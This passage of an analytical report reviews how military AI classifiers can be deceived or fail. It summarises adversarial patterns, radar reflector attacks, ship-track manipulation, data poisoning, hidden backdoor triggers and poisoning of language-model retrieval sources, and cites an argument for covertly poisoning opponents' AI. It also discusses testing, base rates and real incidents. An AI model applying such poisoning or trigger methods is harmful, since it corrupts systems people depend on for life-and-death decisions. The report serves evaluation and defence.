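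A drop in confidence hides the car only if the score falls below the detector's reporting threshold. Suppose the detector normally gives a car a score of 0.9 and reports anything above 0.5. A 70% drop leaves 0.27, so the car goes unreported, but after a 25% drop the score is still 0.68 and the detector reports it. The physical figures also compare patterned cars with bare ones, so some of the effect may come from covering the roof, as the random pattern did in the digital test. The trial is still good evidence that a printed pattern can weaken an unprotected detector outdoors when the attacker knows that detector completely.

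### Radar images

Synthetic aperture radar combines echoes collected along a flight path into a picture of the ground. It works at night and through cloud, but its pictures are hard for people to read, so the user probably depends on software to interpret them. In *SAIPAS*, Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on classifiers trained on MSTAR, a set of radar images of military vehicles released by US defence agencies. The attack places small metal reflectors on and near a vehicle, which show up as bright spots in the picture.

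The main target was AConvNet, a neural network designed for such images, which correctly classified 99.6% of its ordinary test images. The success rate is calculated over the images that the network classifies correctly without the reflectors, and is the share of them that it misclassifies when the reflectors are present.

| Attacker's situation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Reflectors placed at random | 7.4% |
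| Full knowledge of the network, viewing angle unknown | 69.1% |
| Full knowledge of the network and the viewing angle | Up to 99.2% |
| Reflectors designed for AConvNet, tested on the AlexNet network | 76.9% |

Bright spots in arbitrary places do little, so the gap between 7.4% and 69.1% shows that the attack exploits something the network learned. The 99.2% figure deserves less weight because Lemeire and colleagues measured it on the same images they designed the attack for. They point out that earlier studies assumed the attacker knew the radar's viewing angle, which an opponent on the ground often won't know.

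Lemeire and colleagues tested the attack only in simulation. Their model left out radar shadows and echoes that bounce between the vehicle and the reflectors, and it assumed exact placement. If the vehicle moves, somebody has to realign the reflectors. They did not test a defence, and they state that nobody has physically demonstrated an attack of this kind on a radar recognition system.

The networks may be vulnerable partly because they learn to rely on image backgrounds. In *SRAW-Attack* (2026), maps of the image regions that influence a radar classifier concentrate more on the background than on the vehicle. Such a classifier can score well on test images with similar backgrounds while using little information about the vehicle. This would help explain how the same network can have 99.6% accuracy and a 69.1% attack success rate. Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Towards Physically Realizable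 Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, criticise earlier attacks for ignoring physical limits and propose one that resembles electronic jamming. Their claim that a physical version has "strong potential" is a prediction.

### Several sensors at once

There is little reason to expect a pattern that deceives a camera to deceive a radar as well. Walter, Barrett and Tam (2025), in *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness*, based a defence on this principle, using data collected by an uncrewed boat off Plymouth. Three neural networks processed the camera picture and the displays of radar and ships' AIS broadcasts. The defence then raised or lowered the confidence in each detection according to whether the other sensors supported its existence, position and size.

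The attacks tried to make the networks detect objects that didn't exist. The table gives the average confidence in those false objects, so the ideal is zero.

| Attack | No defence | Conventional defence | Cross-checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern in the camera image | 0.50 | 0.43, adversarial training | 0.00 |
| Altered pixels in the radar and AIS displays | 0.69 | 0.33, image compression | 0.54 |
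| One false AIS or radar signal | 0.71 | None tested | 0.00 |
| Three false signals | 0.80 | None tested | 0.69 |
| Five false signals | 0.78 | None tested | 0.64 |

Cross-checking rejected every false object that appeared only in the camera image. It worked much less well against several false signals, probably because some of them matched one another and passed the checks. Simple image compression protected better against altered pixels than cross-checking did, but Walter and colleagues warn that compression can erase small, distant boats.

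The rule that scored perfectly against camera patterns lowers confidence in anything the radar can't confirm, so it will also lower confidence in a real wooden boat with a weak echo. With no attack, cross-checking improved average confidence in real objects, but the results varied more from one object to the next. The camera attack was also designed against the camera network alone. A more capable opponent would target the whole system, including its checks.

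### The Naval Postgraduate School experiment

Many battle management classifiers work on tracks instead of pictures. Neil Rowe's team at the US Naval Postgraduate School tested whether manipulated track data could mislead such classifiers. *Enhancing Trust in Battle-Management Systems That Use Artificial Intelligence* (Rowe, 2023) summarises the project, and *Testing Effects of Potential Adversary Manipulations of Ship-Tracking Data* (Rowe, Lipow and colleagues, 2024) describes the method in detail.

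The task was to predict a ship's type from its behaviour and dimensions, which would help to expose ships that report a false identity. The data covered US coastal waters from 1 to 7 December 2021. The team started with nearly 45 million AIS records and discarded about 71% of them because the ship had barely moved since its previous record. The remaining records formed 15,590 tracks.

The team described each track with ten features. Two were categories, the kind of identity number and the class of radio receiver. The other eight were numbers:

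- the ship's length
- its ratio of width to length
- its average speed
- how much its speed varied
- its average distance from the nearest port
- the number of straight segments in its path
- the number of sharp accelerations
- the share of the week covered by the track

Length was the best single guide to type, followed by the ratio of width to length.

The 2023 summary reports on eight standard learning methods, and the later paper lists nine. The researchers first changed the numerical features by random amounts, but decided that the results were not informative enough. They then changed the features in steps of 0.1 from −1 to 1 and measured accuracy at each step. By the published formula, a change of −1 gives every ship the same value for a feature, which removes all the information in that feature.

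| Method | How it decides | Effect of the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Many decision trees vote | Accuracy fell from 100% to 99.7% at worst |
| Nearest neighbour | Finds the most similar known ships | Little or none |
| Bayesian network | Combines linked probabilities | Fairly resistant |
| Decision table | Looks up a combination of features | Fairly resistant, but fell by nearly 90% in extreme cases when the distance to port changed |
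| Single decision tree | Follows one series of tests | About average |
| Naïve Bayes | Treats every feature as independent evidence | Among the worst, and about 70% worse at −1 than at 1 |
| Logistic models | Add up weighted features | Among the worst, with large drops |

Oddly, accuracy occasionally rose as the changes grew, sometimes above the starting level. Changing two features together usually did no more damage than one well-chosen change, because the second change could undo the effect of the first. Rowe concluded that the team had found no major vulnerability. Very large changes could greatly reduce accuracy, but he expected anyone inspecting the data to notice them.

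The random forest's result is less reassuring than it looks because the team made its test data by altering the training data. The models had therefore already seen these ships, which explains the starting accuracy of 100%. In other tests in the project, accuracy rose from 83.1% to 93.9% when the researchers merged cargo ships and tankers into one class, and those figures are probably closer to performance on new ships. Reusing the training data particularly favours nearest neighbour, since the closest match to a slightly altered ship is usually the original ship.

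Average accuracy is also the wrong way to judge a model when an opponent needs to hide only one ship. If the test covered all 15,590 tracks, an error rate of 0.3% would mean errors on about 47 ships. The data also contained almost no warships. Only two ships were labeled as military, and the team found that both labels were wrong.

Above all, evenly spaced changes are not chosen to target a model's weak point. An adaptive attacker would look for the change that works on one particular ship, adjust it after each failure and allow for any known defence. In the radar experiment, random placement had a success rate of 7.4%. If Lemeire and colleagues had tried only random placement, they might have called their network safe.

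Rowe's optimism has some basis. Ten measurable features give an attacker fewer values to manipulate than 10,000 pixels, and a ship must keep up a false pattern of movement for days to change its averages. A radar or camera can also check the ship's length. A track classifier may therefore be harder to deceive than an image classifier, but only a test in which an attacker searches for weaknesses could establish that. Rowe recommends further work on how an adversary might exploit the sensitivities the team found, and on more complex neural networks.

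### Comparing different models

As a defence, Rowe proposes training several kinds of model on the same trusted data and treating frequent disagreement as a warning. He argues that an input designed to deceive one model will seldom deceive another. This is plausible because the models in his experiment reacted differently, and a change that badly affects a logistic model may leave a random forest unaffected. But neither account reports how often disagreement exposed a manipulated track or raised a false alarm.

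The false alarms could be numerous. Suppose two models are each right about 94% of ordinary ships, their errors are independent, and they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. They will disagree about

2 × 0.94 × 0.06 = 11%

of ordinary ships. With 40 tracks on the screen, an operator would see four or five disagreements before any opponent did anything. Models trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes, which would reduce the false alarms but also make the comparison less informative.

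The radar results partly test the claim that attacks seldom transfer. Reflectors designed against AConvNet deceived AlexNet 76.9% of the time, more often than they deceived AConvNet itself, so comparing the outputs of those two networks would miss many attacks. Adding MobileNetV2, which was consistently the hardest network in the experiment to deceive, would probably expose more of them. A buyer would have to choose models by measuring which attacks they share, because different designs are not enough.

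Comparing models' outputs can't help when the input is false but consistent. If a ship sends false transponder reports that describe a plausible fishing trip, every model receives the same reports and may correctly classify the trip they describe as fishing.

### Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

Perturbation happens when a model is in use, whereas poisoning can happen years earlier. The simplest kind of poisoning changes labels, so that some pictures of tanks in the training set are labelled "truck". Inspectors can find these errors by checking a sample. In clean-label poisoning, the pictures contain subtle changes but the labels stay correct, so an inspector who compared each picture with its label would find nothing wrong. *Adversarial Attack on Autonomous Ships Navigation* applies this method to YOLOv5, a later version of the car detector, using a public set of ship images from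 Singapore.

A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is harder still to find. Suppose a rare marking appears in the training set only on vehicles labelled "civilian". The model can learn that the marking means "civilian" and still classify unmarked vehicles normally. Acceptance tests will not reveal the trigger unless a test picture contains the marking, because the trigger barely affects scores on unmarked pictures. Researchers have studied such triggers in models for satellite imagery since at least 2022 (cited in He, 2026, *The emerging AI battlespace*).

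Possible sources of corruption include public data sets, shared pre-trained models, contractors who label images, and insiders. Hershkovitz argues in *Data Poisoning Primer* (2026) that defenders have the harder task, because planting corrupted material can take few resources while finding it takes many. Hershkovitz also warns that a trigger can stay inactive until a crisis, when there is little time to investigate.

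### Corrupted sources for language models

A language model can give a false answer even if its training data was sound. Many systems search a collection of documents for each question and pass the results to the model, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Anyone who can add a false document to that collection may change the answer without altering the model. The reliability of software such as Maven's language-model layer, which can answer questions about uploaded documents, therefore depends on who can add documents.

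As in data fusion, copies of one false report can look like independent confirmation. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* argues that armed forces increase this risk when they mix open and commercial sources with their own intelligence, although more data also makes the software more useful. It gives the example of a Chinese cargo ship that US forces nearly boarded, though that case involved no known attack on the data.

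Hershkovitz describes four prominent cases of poisoning, none of them military:

| Case | What happened | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Tay chatbot, 2016 | Users quickly redirected its behaviour through conversation | Live input can corrupt a system that learns from it |
| Wikipedia and the LAION image collection, 2023 | Small changes to widely copied resources could enter training data | The route into large data sets exists |
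| Pravda network, 2014–2025 | A Russian-linked network put manipulated content into open sources, including Wikipedia | Hostile material reaches places where models look |
| Warfarin study, 2018 | Small changes to patient data misdirected a model for a blood-thinning drug | Limited poisoning can have serious effects |

The Pravda case is the closest to a state operation against language models. The evidence that false material was placed is stronger than the evidence that it had an effect, since Hershkovitz says only that the material may later enter training data or appear in retrieved results. Poisoned sources can also weaken human checking. An analyst who looks up a doubtful answer in Wikipedia may find the same false article that the model took it from.

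### Provenance, robust training and certified bounds

Data provenance is a record of where each item came from, who changed it and which models used it. If a source turns out to be corrupt, developers can identify the affected models and retrain them without it. A digital fingerprint can show that nobody has altered a file since the record began, but not that the file was accurate to begin with. An insider with permission to add data will leave a record that looks normal even if the data is false. Hershkovitz recommends that agencies require these controls when they create a data set, not only when they put a model into service.

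Adversarial training adds manipulated examples, with their correct labels, to the training set. Walter and colleagues added 197 patterned images, about a tenth of the total, and average confidence in the false objects fell only from 0.50 to 0.43. The model also became slightly less accurate on ordinary images. More examples might have helped, but a model trained against one kind of manipulation may still fail against another, and defenders may not know which kind an opponent will use.

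A certified bound gives a mathematical guarantee in place of a list of attacks that failed. For the invented bomber classifier, the image scores 5 and the sizes of the weights add up to 10. If no pixel changes by more than *e*, the score can fall by at most 10*e*. The label therefore cannot change while

*e* < 5 / 10 = 0.5

No attack that stays within the proven limit on pixel changes will work, whatever search method the attacker uses. This limit is much harder to calculate for a neural network, and the limit developers can prove is often far smaller than the change the network would withstand. A printed pattern can also change some pixels by the full range of 100, far more than a guarantee of 0.5 per pixel covers.

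Developers can also certify a bound on the effect of poisoning. Suppose they divide the training data into 100 separate parts, train one model on each and let the models vote. Each corrupted item can affect only the model trained on its part. If the vote is 70 to 30 for "airliner", 19 corrupted items can at worst reduce it to 51 to 49, so the label does not change. But each model learns from only 1% of the data, so it will probably be less accurate.

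Both guarantees ensure only that a label will not change, so if a classifier has already labelled an airliner a bomber, that wrong label could be certified. None of the radar, overhead-imagery or ship experiments described above tested a certified bound, so they do not show how large a guarantee a military classifier could support.

### Demonstrated and predicted attacks

| Attack | Strongest demonstration cited here | Still a prediction |
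|---|---|---|
| Patterns against overhead cameras | Outdoor trial with printed patterns and full knowledge of the detector | Success against an unknown military detector with several sensors |
| Reflectors against radar classifiers | Simulation based on real radar images | Any physical success |
| Manipulated ship tracks | Even changes to real AIS data, with no major weakness found | What an adaptive attacker could do |
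| Poisoned training data and triggers | Research experiments | A trigger in a fielded weapon or command system |
| Corrupted open sources | Hostile material placed in public sources | A changed military decision |

No source cited here confirms that perturbation or poisoning has affected a battle management system in combat. DARPA's programme description *SABER* states that such attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings" and that the risk on the battlefield is largely unknown. The lack of confirmed cases is only weakly reassuring, because the victim of a successful attack might blame ordinary error, and a government that discovered one would have good reasons to keep it secret.

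Some military writers want their own side to use these methods. Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) that the United States should secretly poison opponents' military AI, preferably through a person inside the organisation that builds it. He cites no case in which anyone has done so. He accepts that a corrupted system could misidentify a target and cause destruction, and that the opponent might blame the United States if it harmed civilians.

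DARPA's programme is meant to replace some of the guesswork with tests. Its manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told DARPA that there is no well-developed way to assess fielded military AI for these weaknesses. The programme is forming a team to attack autonomous ground vehicles and drones under realistic conditions. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract for part of the work. AFCEA describes four months of planning, then four exercises over nine months. The attackers must consider effects on several sensors, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). The ground vehicle carries cameras and a laser scanner, and the drone carries ordinary and thermal cameras, so a printed pattern that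 deceives one camera may not be enough.

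## Errors that need no adversary

A classifier can mislead a commander even if nobody has tampered with its data or its sensors. Most of the objects a radar detects are harmless, so even a low error rate produces many false alarms. Conditions also drift from those in the training data. People and software often pass on an early mistake without noting how uncertain the original classification was.

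### Base rates

Suppose 1,000 tracks cross an area and 10 of them are hostile. This share, 1%, is the base rate. A classifier catches 95% of the hostile tracks and wrongly flags 5% of the others:

| Tracks | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hostile | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| 990 others | 49.5 | 940.5 |

On average the system raises 59 alarms, of which 9.5 (16%) are correct, even though the classifier labels about 95% of all tracks correctly. A program that never raised an alarm would label about 99% of tracks correctly, so overall accuracy is a poor measure when threats are rare.

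| Change | Alarms | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59 | 16% |
| The classifier catches every hostile track | 59.5 | 17% |
| It wrongly flags 1% of the others instead of 5% | 19.4 | 49% |
| 100 of the 1,000 tracks are hostile | 140 | 68% |
| Only 1 of the 1,000 is hostile | 51 | 2% |

A higher catch rate hardly helps, because nearly all the alarms come from harmless tracks. The last two rows use the same classifier as the first, so its alarms can be fairly trustworthy in a major attack and almost always false on a quiet day.

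The base rate in a test set matters for the same reason. Developers often include equal numbers of hostile and harmless examples, because a set with very few hostile ones would reveal little about misses. On a balanced set, 95% of this classifier's alarms would be right. A buyer who took that figure as a forecast would expect one in 20 alarms to be false, but in use five in six would be.

A second check can make alarms much more reliable if its errors are independent of the first's. If a second classifier has the same error rates and the system raises an alarm only when both flag a track, 78% of alarms are right, though the system misses slightly more hostile tracks. But if the second classifier repeats half of the first one's false alarms, perhaps because both learned from the same pictures, only 27% are right.

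Even the original alarm is useful. A flagged track has a 16% chance of being hostile, 16 times that of an average track, and only about one unflagged track in 1,900 is hostile. The alarm can therefore justify a closer look at a track, but not the use of force.

### Distribution shift

All these figures hold only if error rates are the same in use as in testing. Often they aren't, because of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. New terrain, a different season, a replacement sensor or a change in how people behave can all cause it.

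Classifiers can lose accuracy even when conditions barely change. In 2019 researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built a new test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Existing classifiers were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new set than on the original.

According to figures from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps that Bloomberg reported in 2024, soldiers recognised tanks with 84% accuracy and Maven's computer vision with about 60%. In snow, the software's accuracy fell to about 30% or less. Newer models may well do better, but a drop this large shows why an average over all weather is of little use to a unit fighting in winter.

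Shift is more dangerous when the model's confidence scores stay high. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental target-recognition program trained on data that showed a single missile from an oblique angle. Given data from another sensor that viewed several missiles from almost directly overhead, the program was right about 25% of the time, but its confidence scores were about 90%. Simpson blamed the training data. An officer who required 80% confidence before acting would have accepted most of the program's detections, and about three-quarters of those would have been wrong.

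### Measuring calibration

A calibrated model is right 90% of the time when its stated confidence is 90%. Testers check this by sorting outputs into groups with similar confidence. In each group they compare the average confidence with the share that turned out to be right, then average the gaps, weighted by the number of outputs in each group:

calibration error = Σ (*n* / *N*) × |share right − average confidence|

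Here *n* is the number of outputs in a group and *N* is the total. Suppose a model gives 100 tracks a confidence of 90% and another 100 a confidence of 60%. In the original tests, 90 of the first group and 60 of the second are right, so the calibration error is zero. In a new theatre, 60 of the first group and 45 of the second are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 30 and 15 percentage points, which average to a calibration error of 22.5 points.

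Developers can often correct the confidence values with a simple adjustment, but to calculate it they need confirmed identities from the new conditions, and they have few of these in the first days of a war. Good calibration is also not enough for choosing which track to look at. If 1% of tracks are hostile, a program that gives every track a 1% chance of being hostile is perfectly calibrated but gives no reason to look at one track before another.

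Distribution shift also affects statistical rules and tables written by experts. Suppose that in peacetime 5% of harmless aircraft and 90% of hostile ones fly off the civil air routes. Leaving a route then has a likelihood ratio of 18, which raises the probability that an aircraft is hostile from a prior of 10% to 67%. When war begins, governments close part of the airspace and 60% of harmless aircraft leave their usual routes. The correct ratio is now 1.5 and the correct probability 14%, but the software will still calculate 67% until somebody changes the table. The number of harmless aircraft that trigger the rule also rises twelvefold, at a time when staff have the least time to check them.

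Shift can also be slow and have no obvious cause, as in the trial by Abdul Razak and colleagues, where ships' radio fingerprints changed and the false-alarm rate roughly quadrupled.

### How an early error hardens

Each step in battle management takes the previous step's output as its input. If a step passes on only its most likely answer, the next one treats that answer as certain. The following example uses invented probabilities, each of which assumes that the steps before it were right:

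| Step | Confidence at this step | What it passes on | Chance that everything so far is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | 90% that the image shows track 12 | "Image of track 12" | 90% |
| Identification | 85% that the object is a missile launcher | "Launcher" | 77% |
| Situation assessment | 80% that the launcher is preparing to fire | "Launcher preparing to fire" | 61% |
| Recommendation | None given | "Strike within five minutes" | 61% |

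An officer who asks how certain the assessment is may be told "80%", the figure from the last step that calculated a confidence. The real figure is 61%, and the final recommendation includes no figure. Later evidence may not correct the error. Once track 12 is labelled "launcher", an analyst may read an ambiguous heat signature as an engine warming up, and the software may count that reading as new evidence for the label.

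The obvious remedy is to pass on every possibility with its probability, as the NATO identification standard intends. This takes more bandwidth and computing power, and a screen showing every alternative for every track would be unreadable. A reasonable compromise is to keep the alternatives in the data and show one overall figure, with a warning when a single weak step accounts for most of the doubt.

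Even without machine learning, a small error can lead a system to dismiss a real threat. In February 1991 a US Patriot missile battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to engage an Iraqi Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers. The battery's software measured time in tenths of a second, and its stored value for one tenth was slightly too small. Congress's auditors, now called the Government Accountability Office, found that after about 100 hours of continuous operation the error had grown to a third of a second. The Scud travelled more than half a kilometre in that time. The software therefore searched the wrong part of the sky for a second detection, found nothing, and dismissed the first detection as false. The Army had not expected batteries to run for so long without a restart. Israeli users had reported the drift two weeks earlier, and corrected software reached Dhahran the day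 after the attack.

### The Chinese cargo ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese cargo ship because of a false intelligence report that an analyst had produced with a chatbot. CNN revealed the incident in September, citing four anonymous sources. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, a summary of the CNN report, the analyst worked for a special operations command and used the chatbot to examine intelligence about the ship's manifest. The information came from Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and wrongly identified the ship's cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme.

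The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report. This added no evidence and removed the clearest sign that the conclusion had come from AI. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, the report looked like any other, and commanders treated it as accurate. Boarding teams were getting ready and military aircraft were in the air when officials took a closer look, learned that AI had produced the report's contents, and found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called off the operation before anyone approached the ship. One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war".

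The late check caught the error, but commanders had already committed aircraft and people, and nothing public explains what prompted the check. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* points out that it is also not publicly known which checks the report passed before it reached the staff planning the boarding. If officials looked closely only because an armed boarding of a Chinese ship is so serious, they might have missed a similar error about a less sensitive vessel.

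Base rates should have made the claim suspect from the start. Suppose one cargo ship in 10,000 in the region carries nuclear weapons components, and a chatbot is 100 times as likely to report them when they are there as when they are not. The chance that its report is right is then about 1%. Both numbers are invented, and the analyst may have had other reasons to suspect this ship. Even so, a conclusion about a rare event needs much stronger evidence than one about a common event, and an analyst can follow the standard report format without stating how rare the event is.

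CNN could not determine what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The Standard's *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, an AFP account, adds that CNN did not give the ship's destination. Without knowing what the cargo was, outsiders can't tell whether the chatbot invented the components or misread a real entry, such as an industrial part with both civil and nuclear uses. The difference matters for prevention, because requiring a quotation from the manifest would expose an invention, but only someone with technical knowledge would catch a misreading.

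The claim also became stronger as it spread. CNN's sources spoke of components linked to a weapons programme, but TechRadar reported "nuclear arms on board" in its headline.

CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the US military has no common standard for checking AI-generated information. The number of such errors probably grows with use. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million Pentagon personnel used the department's GenAI.mil service within five months and sent it tens of millions of prompts. If one answer in 10,000 contained a serious mistake that its reader missed, 20 million prompts would produce 2,000 such mistakes. Most would concern routine office work, but some could enter intelligence files.

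### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two US Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, southern Iran. More than 150 people died, including at least 123 children. The site had once been part of a military compound, and out-of-date target data was soon suspected as the cause.

The United States has published no official findings. An internal inquiry began in March. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in mid-October that officials said the inquiry had been nearly complete for months. Hegseth's advisers had told Pentagon staff that they planned to hold the report until after the elections, although nobody had made a final decision on timing. In public, the Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the armed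 services committee the final report within 30 days of completion, but that deadline would not start while the inquiry remained formally open.

The only published official findings come from a United Nations fact-finding mission, which reported on 17 September that it had reasonable grounds to believe that US forces carried out the strike and that it was an indiscriminate attack amounting to a war crime. According to *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the mission concluded that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and had failed to verify it adequately. The mission also criticised the failure to update the targeting intelligence and to confirm that the building was a military objective, and it found no evidence of military use. The Reuters report does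 not mention AI.

Claims about AI come from a Bloomberg investigation that cites officials familiar with the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that by 2017 satellite images showed walls between the school and the compound, and separate entrances. Images from 2018 showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. In 2019 a US analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence system that was not connected to the main database from which planners draw targets. Staff reviewed the building again in later years but did not update the main database.

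On this account the original error was an old label, and the correction existed for seven years where no targeting software could find it. A tracking filter handles old information better, because it raises a track's stated uncertainty when reports stop. A database entry labelled "military facility" looks as certain after ten years as on its first day unless someone records when an analyst last confirmed it and the software uses that date. At an invented rate of 1% of such sites changing their use each year, about 86 of every 1,000 labels would be wrong after nine years. Planners could measure the real rate by rechecking a random sample.

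The officials also said that some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. They also cited the order for an overwhelming first assault, which shortened the time for finalising targets, and Pentagon cuts to the staff who work on protecting civilians. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If a proper recheck of one target takes half an hour, rechecking 1,000 takes 500 hours. Staff could have done much of it before the war, but only with enough time and people.

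According to Zee News, Palantir denies responsibility for the data that Maven draws on and for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and says there is no indication that its software failed. The company has an interest in saying so, but nothing public suggests that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school by itself. After the strike, Palantir built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. This suggests that Maven did not reliably do this before, so staff who counted on it to catch inconsistencies may have been relying on a check that did not exist.

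An AI role in the Minab strike is therefore reported but not officially established. The press accounts all rely on Bloomberg, so their agreement doesn't strengthen the case. If the officials' account is right, AI's role came from how people used the software, and a strike planned on paper from the same database could have hit the same building. AI may still have made the error more likely by letting staff process targets faster than they could check them, but there isn't enough published evidence to determine how much difference that made.

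### Looking for hazards in advance

Engineers can search for failures like these before a system enters service. In *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management*, Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues (2021) did so for software that helps crews with air and missile defence. The five students at the US Naval Postgraduate School divided an engagement into four functions: sensing, communicating, engaging and assessing whether the target was destroyed. For each function, they listed what could go wrong and what harm might follow.

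They then worked through three scenarios, each built around a different weakness:

| Scenario | Weakness examined | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile defence | The crew distrust the software | They may ignore a correct warning |
| Ship self-defence | Faulty, old or irrelevant training data | The ship may miss an attack or fire on something harmless |
| Defence of a wider area | Strategic and theatre-level priorities conflict | Software aids may disagree about what to do |

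For the ship, Cruz and colleagues drew separate failure trees for an incoming attack and for an attack on non-hostile objects. A failure tree starts with the harm and traces it back through the events that could cause it. Separate trees are useful because fixing one failure can make the other worse. For example, adding more images of missiles to the training set could help the classifier miss fewer missiles but make it more likely to label a business jet as a missile.

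Base rates explain how distrust can be a hazard alongside the reliance on Maven that officials described. A crew who find that five in six alarms are false have good reason to doubt the next one, even though it may be real. Staff who rarely learn whether the software was right do not have that experience to temper their trust.

Cruz and colleagues also warn in their summary that when one aid disagrees with another, software could choose the wrong action and let a threat reach friendly forces. Designers have to decide in advance which aid prevails or whether a person must settle the disagreement, and whether that person would have time to do so.

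The team rated the failure modes as low, moderate or high risk using a framework from NIST, the US standards institute, and assigned countermeasures to five phases of a system's life, from the first concept to operation and support. Assigning them by phase is sensible because developers can fix poor training data much more cheaply before they build a system around it. However, the ratings are judgements, because the team did not measure how often any failure occurs. It drew the scenarios partly from members' own experience, which included work at the Missile Defense Agency and service in the Marine Corps. A hazard study can list only the failures that somebody thinks of, so it would help testers decide what to test but can't replace testing.

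### What adequate testing needs

**Rare cases.** Testers need enough examples of the rare events that matter most. If a classifier catches 19 of 20 hostile aircraft in a test, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to nearly 100%. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one in 100, testers need about 300 hostile examples without a single miss. If 1% of tracks are hostile, they must record about 30,000 tracks to get those examples. To show at the same confidence level that software recommends force against fewer than one harmless aircraft in 10,000, they need about 30,000 harmless aircraft without an error.

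No air force has enough recordings of real attacks for testing, so testers have to add simulated ones. They should then recalculate the results for the base rate of attacks expected in use and report results for difficult groups separately. Few airliners have dead transponders, so a system could get every such case wrong with almost no effect on its average score.

Rowe's ship-tracking experiment had no adaptive attackers. A fair test needs them to make the deception realistic, and they should not work for the team that built the software.

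**Whole-chain trials.** Testing each part alone would probably not have prevented the strike on Minab. If the reported account is right, the 2019 analyst saw the change, the intelligence system stored the note, and Maven displayed the data it received. The failure was the missing connection between them. Testers could look for such gaps by planting known errors at the start of the chain. For example, they could put 100 out-of-date site records into a training copy of the target database, run a normal planning cycle with real staff under realistic time pressure, and count how many reach the approved list. Repeating the exercise without the software would show whether the software removes errors or only passes them along faster.

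**Monitoring after fielding.** Tests before delivery can't cover conditions that nobody foresaw. The operators' records should contain the input, the model version, its output and stated confidence, the person's decision and, where possible, what the object really was. Software can then warn when current inputs no longer resemble the training data. Checking the error rate takes more effort. If about 16% of alarms are correct, staff would have to establish the truth about some 200 alarms to measure that share to within 5 percentage points. The example classifier would raise that many over about 3,500 tracks. Staff would also need to sample unflagged tracks to find misses. The count has to start again whenever the model changes.

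The usual objection to this testing is that it takes too long, which is a reasonable concern if every update requires 30,000 cases. Slow targeting can also lead to deaths, and a test programme of several years would produce results for software that developers had replaced long before. Delay is less of a concern if a fixed set of difficult cases runs automatically on each new version, with slower trials for any software whose output can lead to the use of force.

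### The US record in 2025 and 2026

Public results from US programmes cover little of this:

| Need | What is public |
|---|---|
| Rare cases in known numbers | The Air Force's DASH accounts gave percentages of viable plans without the number of plans or crews |
| Realistic deception | DARPA is preparing attacks on ground vehicles and drones |
| Whole-chain trials | The MASH experiment linked three planning tools in simulation, with no published figure for quality |
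| Monitoring after fielding | Officials have given numbers of Maven users and of targets struck, but no error rates |

Secret tests may be better because the Pentagon has good reasons not to tell opponents when its classifiers fail. It could still give the results to congressional committees or cleared auditors.

In April 2025, the Government Accountability Office found that the Pentagon lacked a framework for connecting the services' sensors and forces and did not track progress toward specific goals. Without a stated goal, such as a maximum share of wrong identifications, a tester can measure a system's performance but has no standard by which to fail it. In his March 2026 order on Maven, Feinberg promised testing standards, which could fill that gap.

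Fewer people outside the programmes can now apply such a standard. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to cut its staff from 94 people to 46. The office independently oversees realistic testing of the Pentagon's major systems, and he argued that it duplicated work elsewhere in the department. The armed services run their own tests, but they also buy the systems and want them in use quickly. An independent office has less reason to accept a balanced test set, a favourable simulation or a speed figure in place of an error rate.

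## Human review of machine rankings

Officials usually answer concerns about wrong labels and ranks by saying that a person reviews the output before anyone acts on it. This review prevents harm only if the reviewer can recognise a wrong output and stop it. Official inquiries into two older weapon systems show how people fail to do so, and a recent experiment with future US Army officers measured how often they follow wrong advice.

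### What a reviewer needs

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, by Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), draws on earlier work that sets four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer must have the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise an error, control over their own actions (which an exhausted person may lack) and the motivation to do the job properly.

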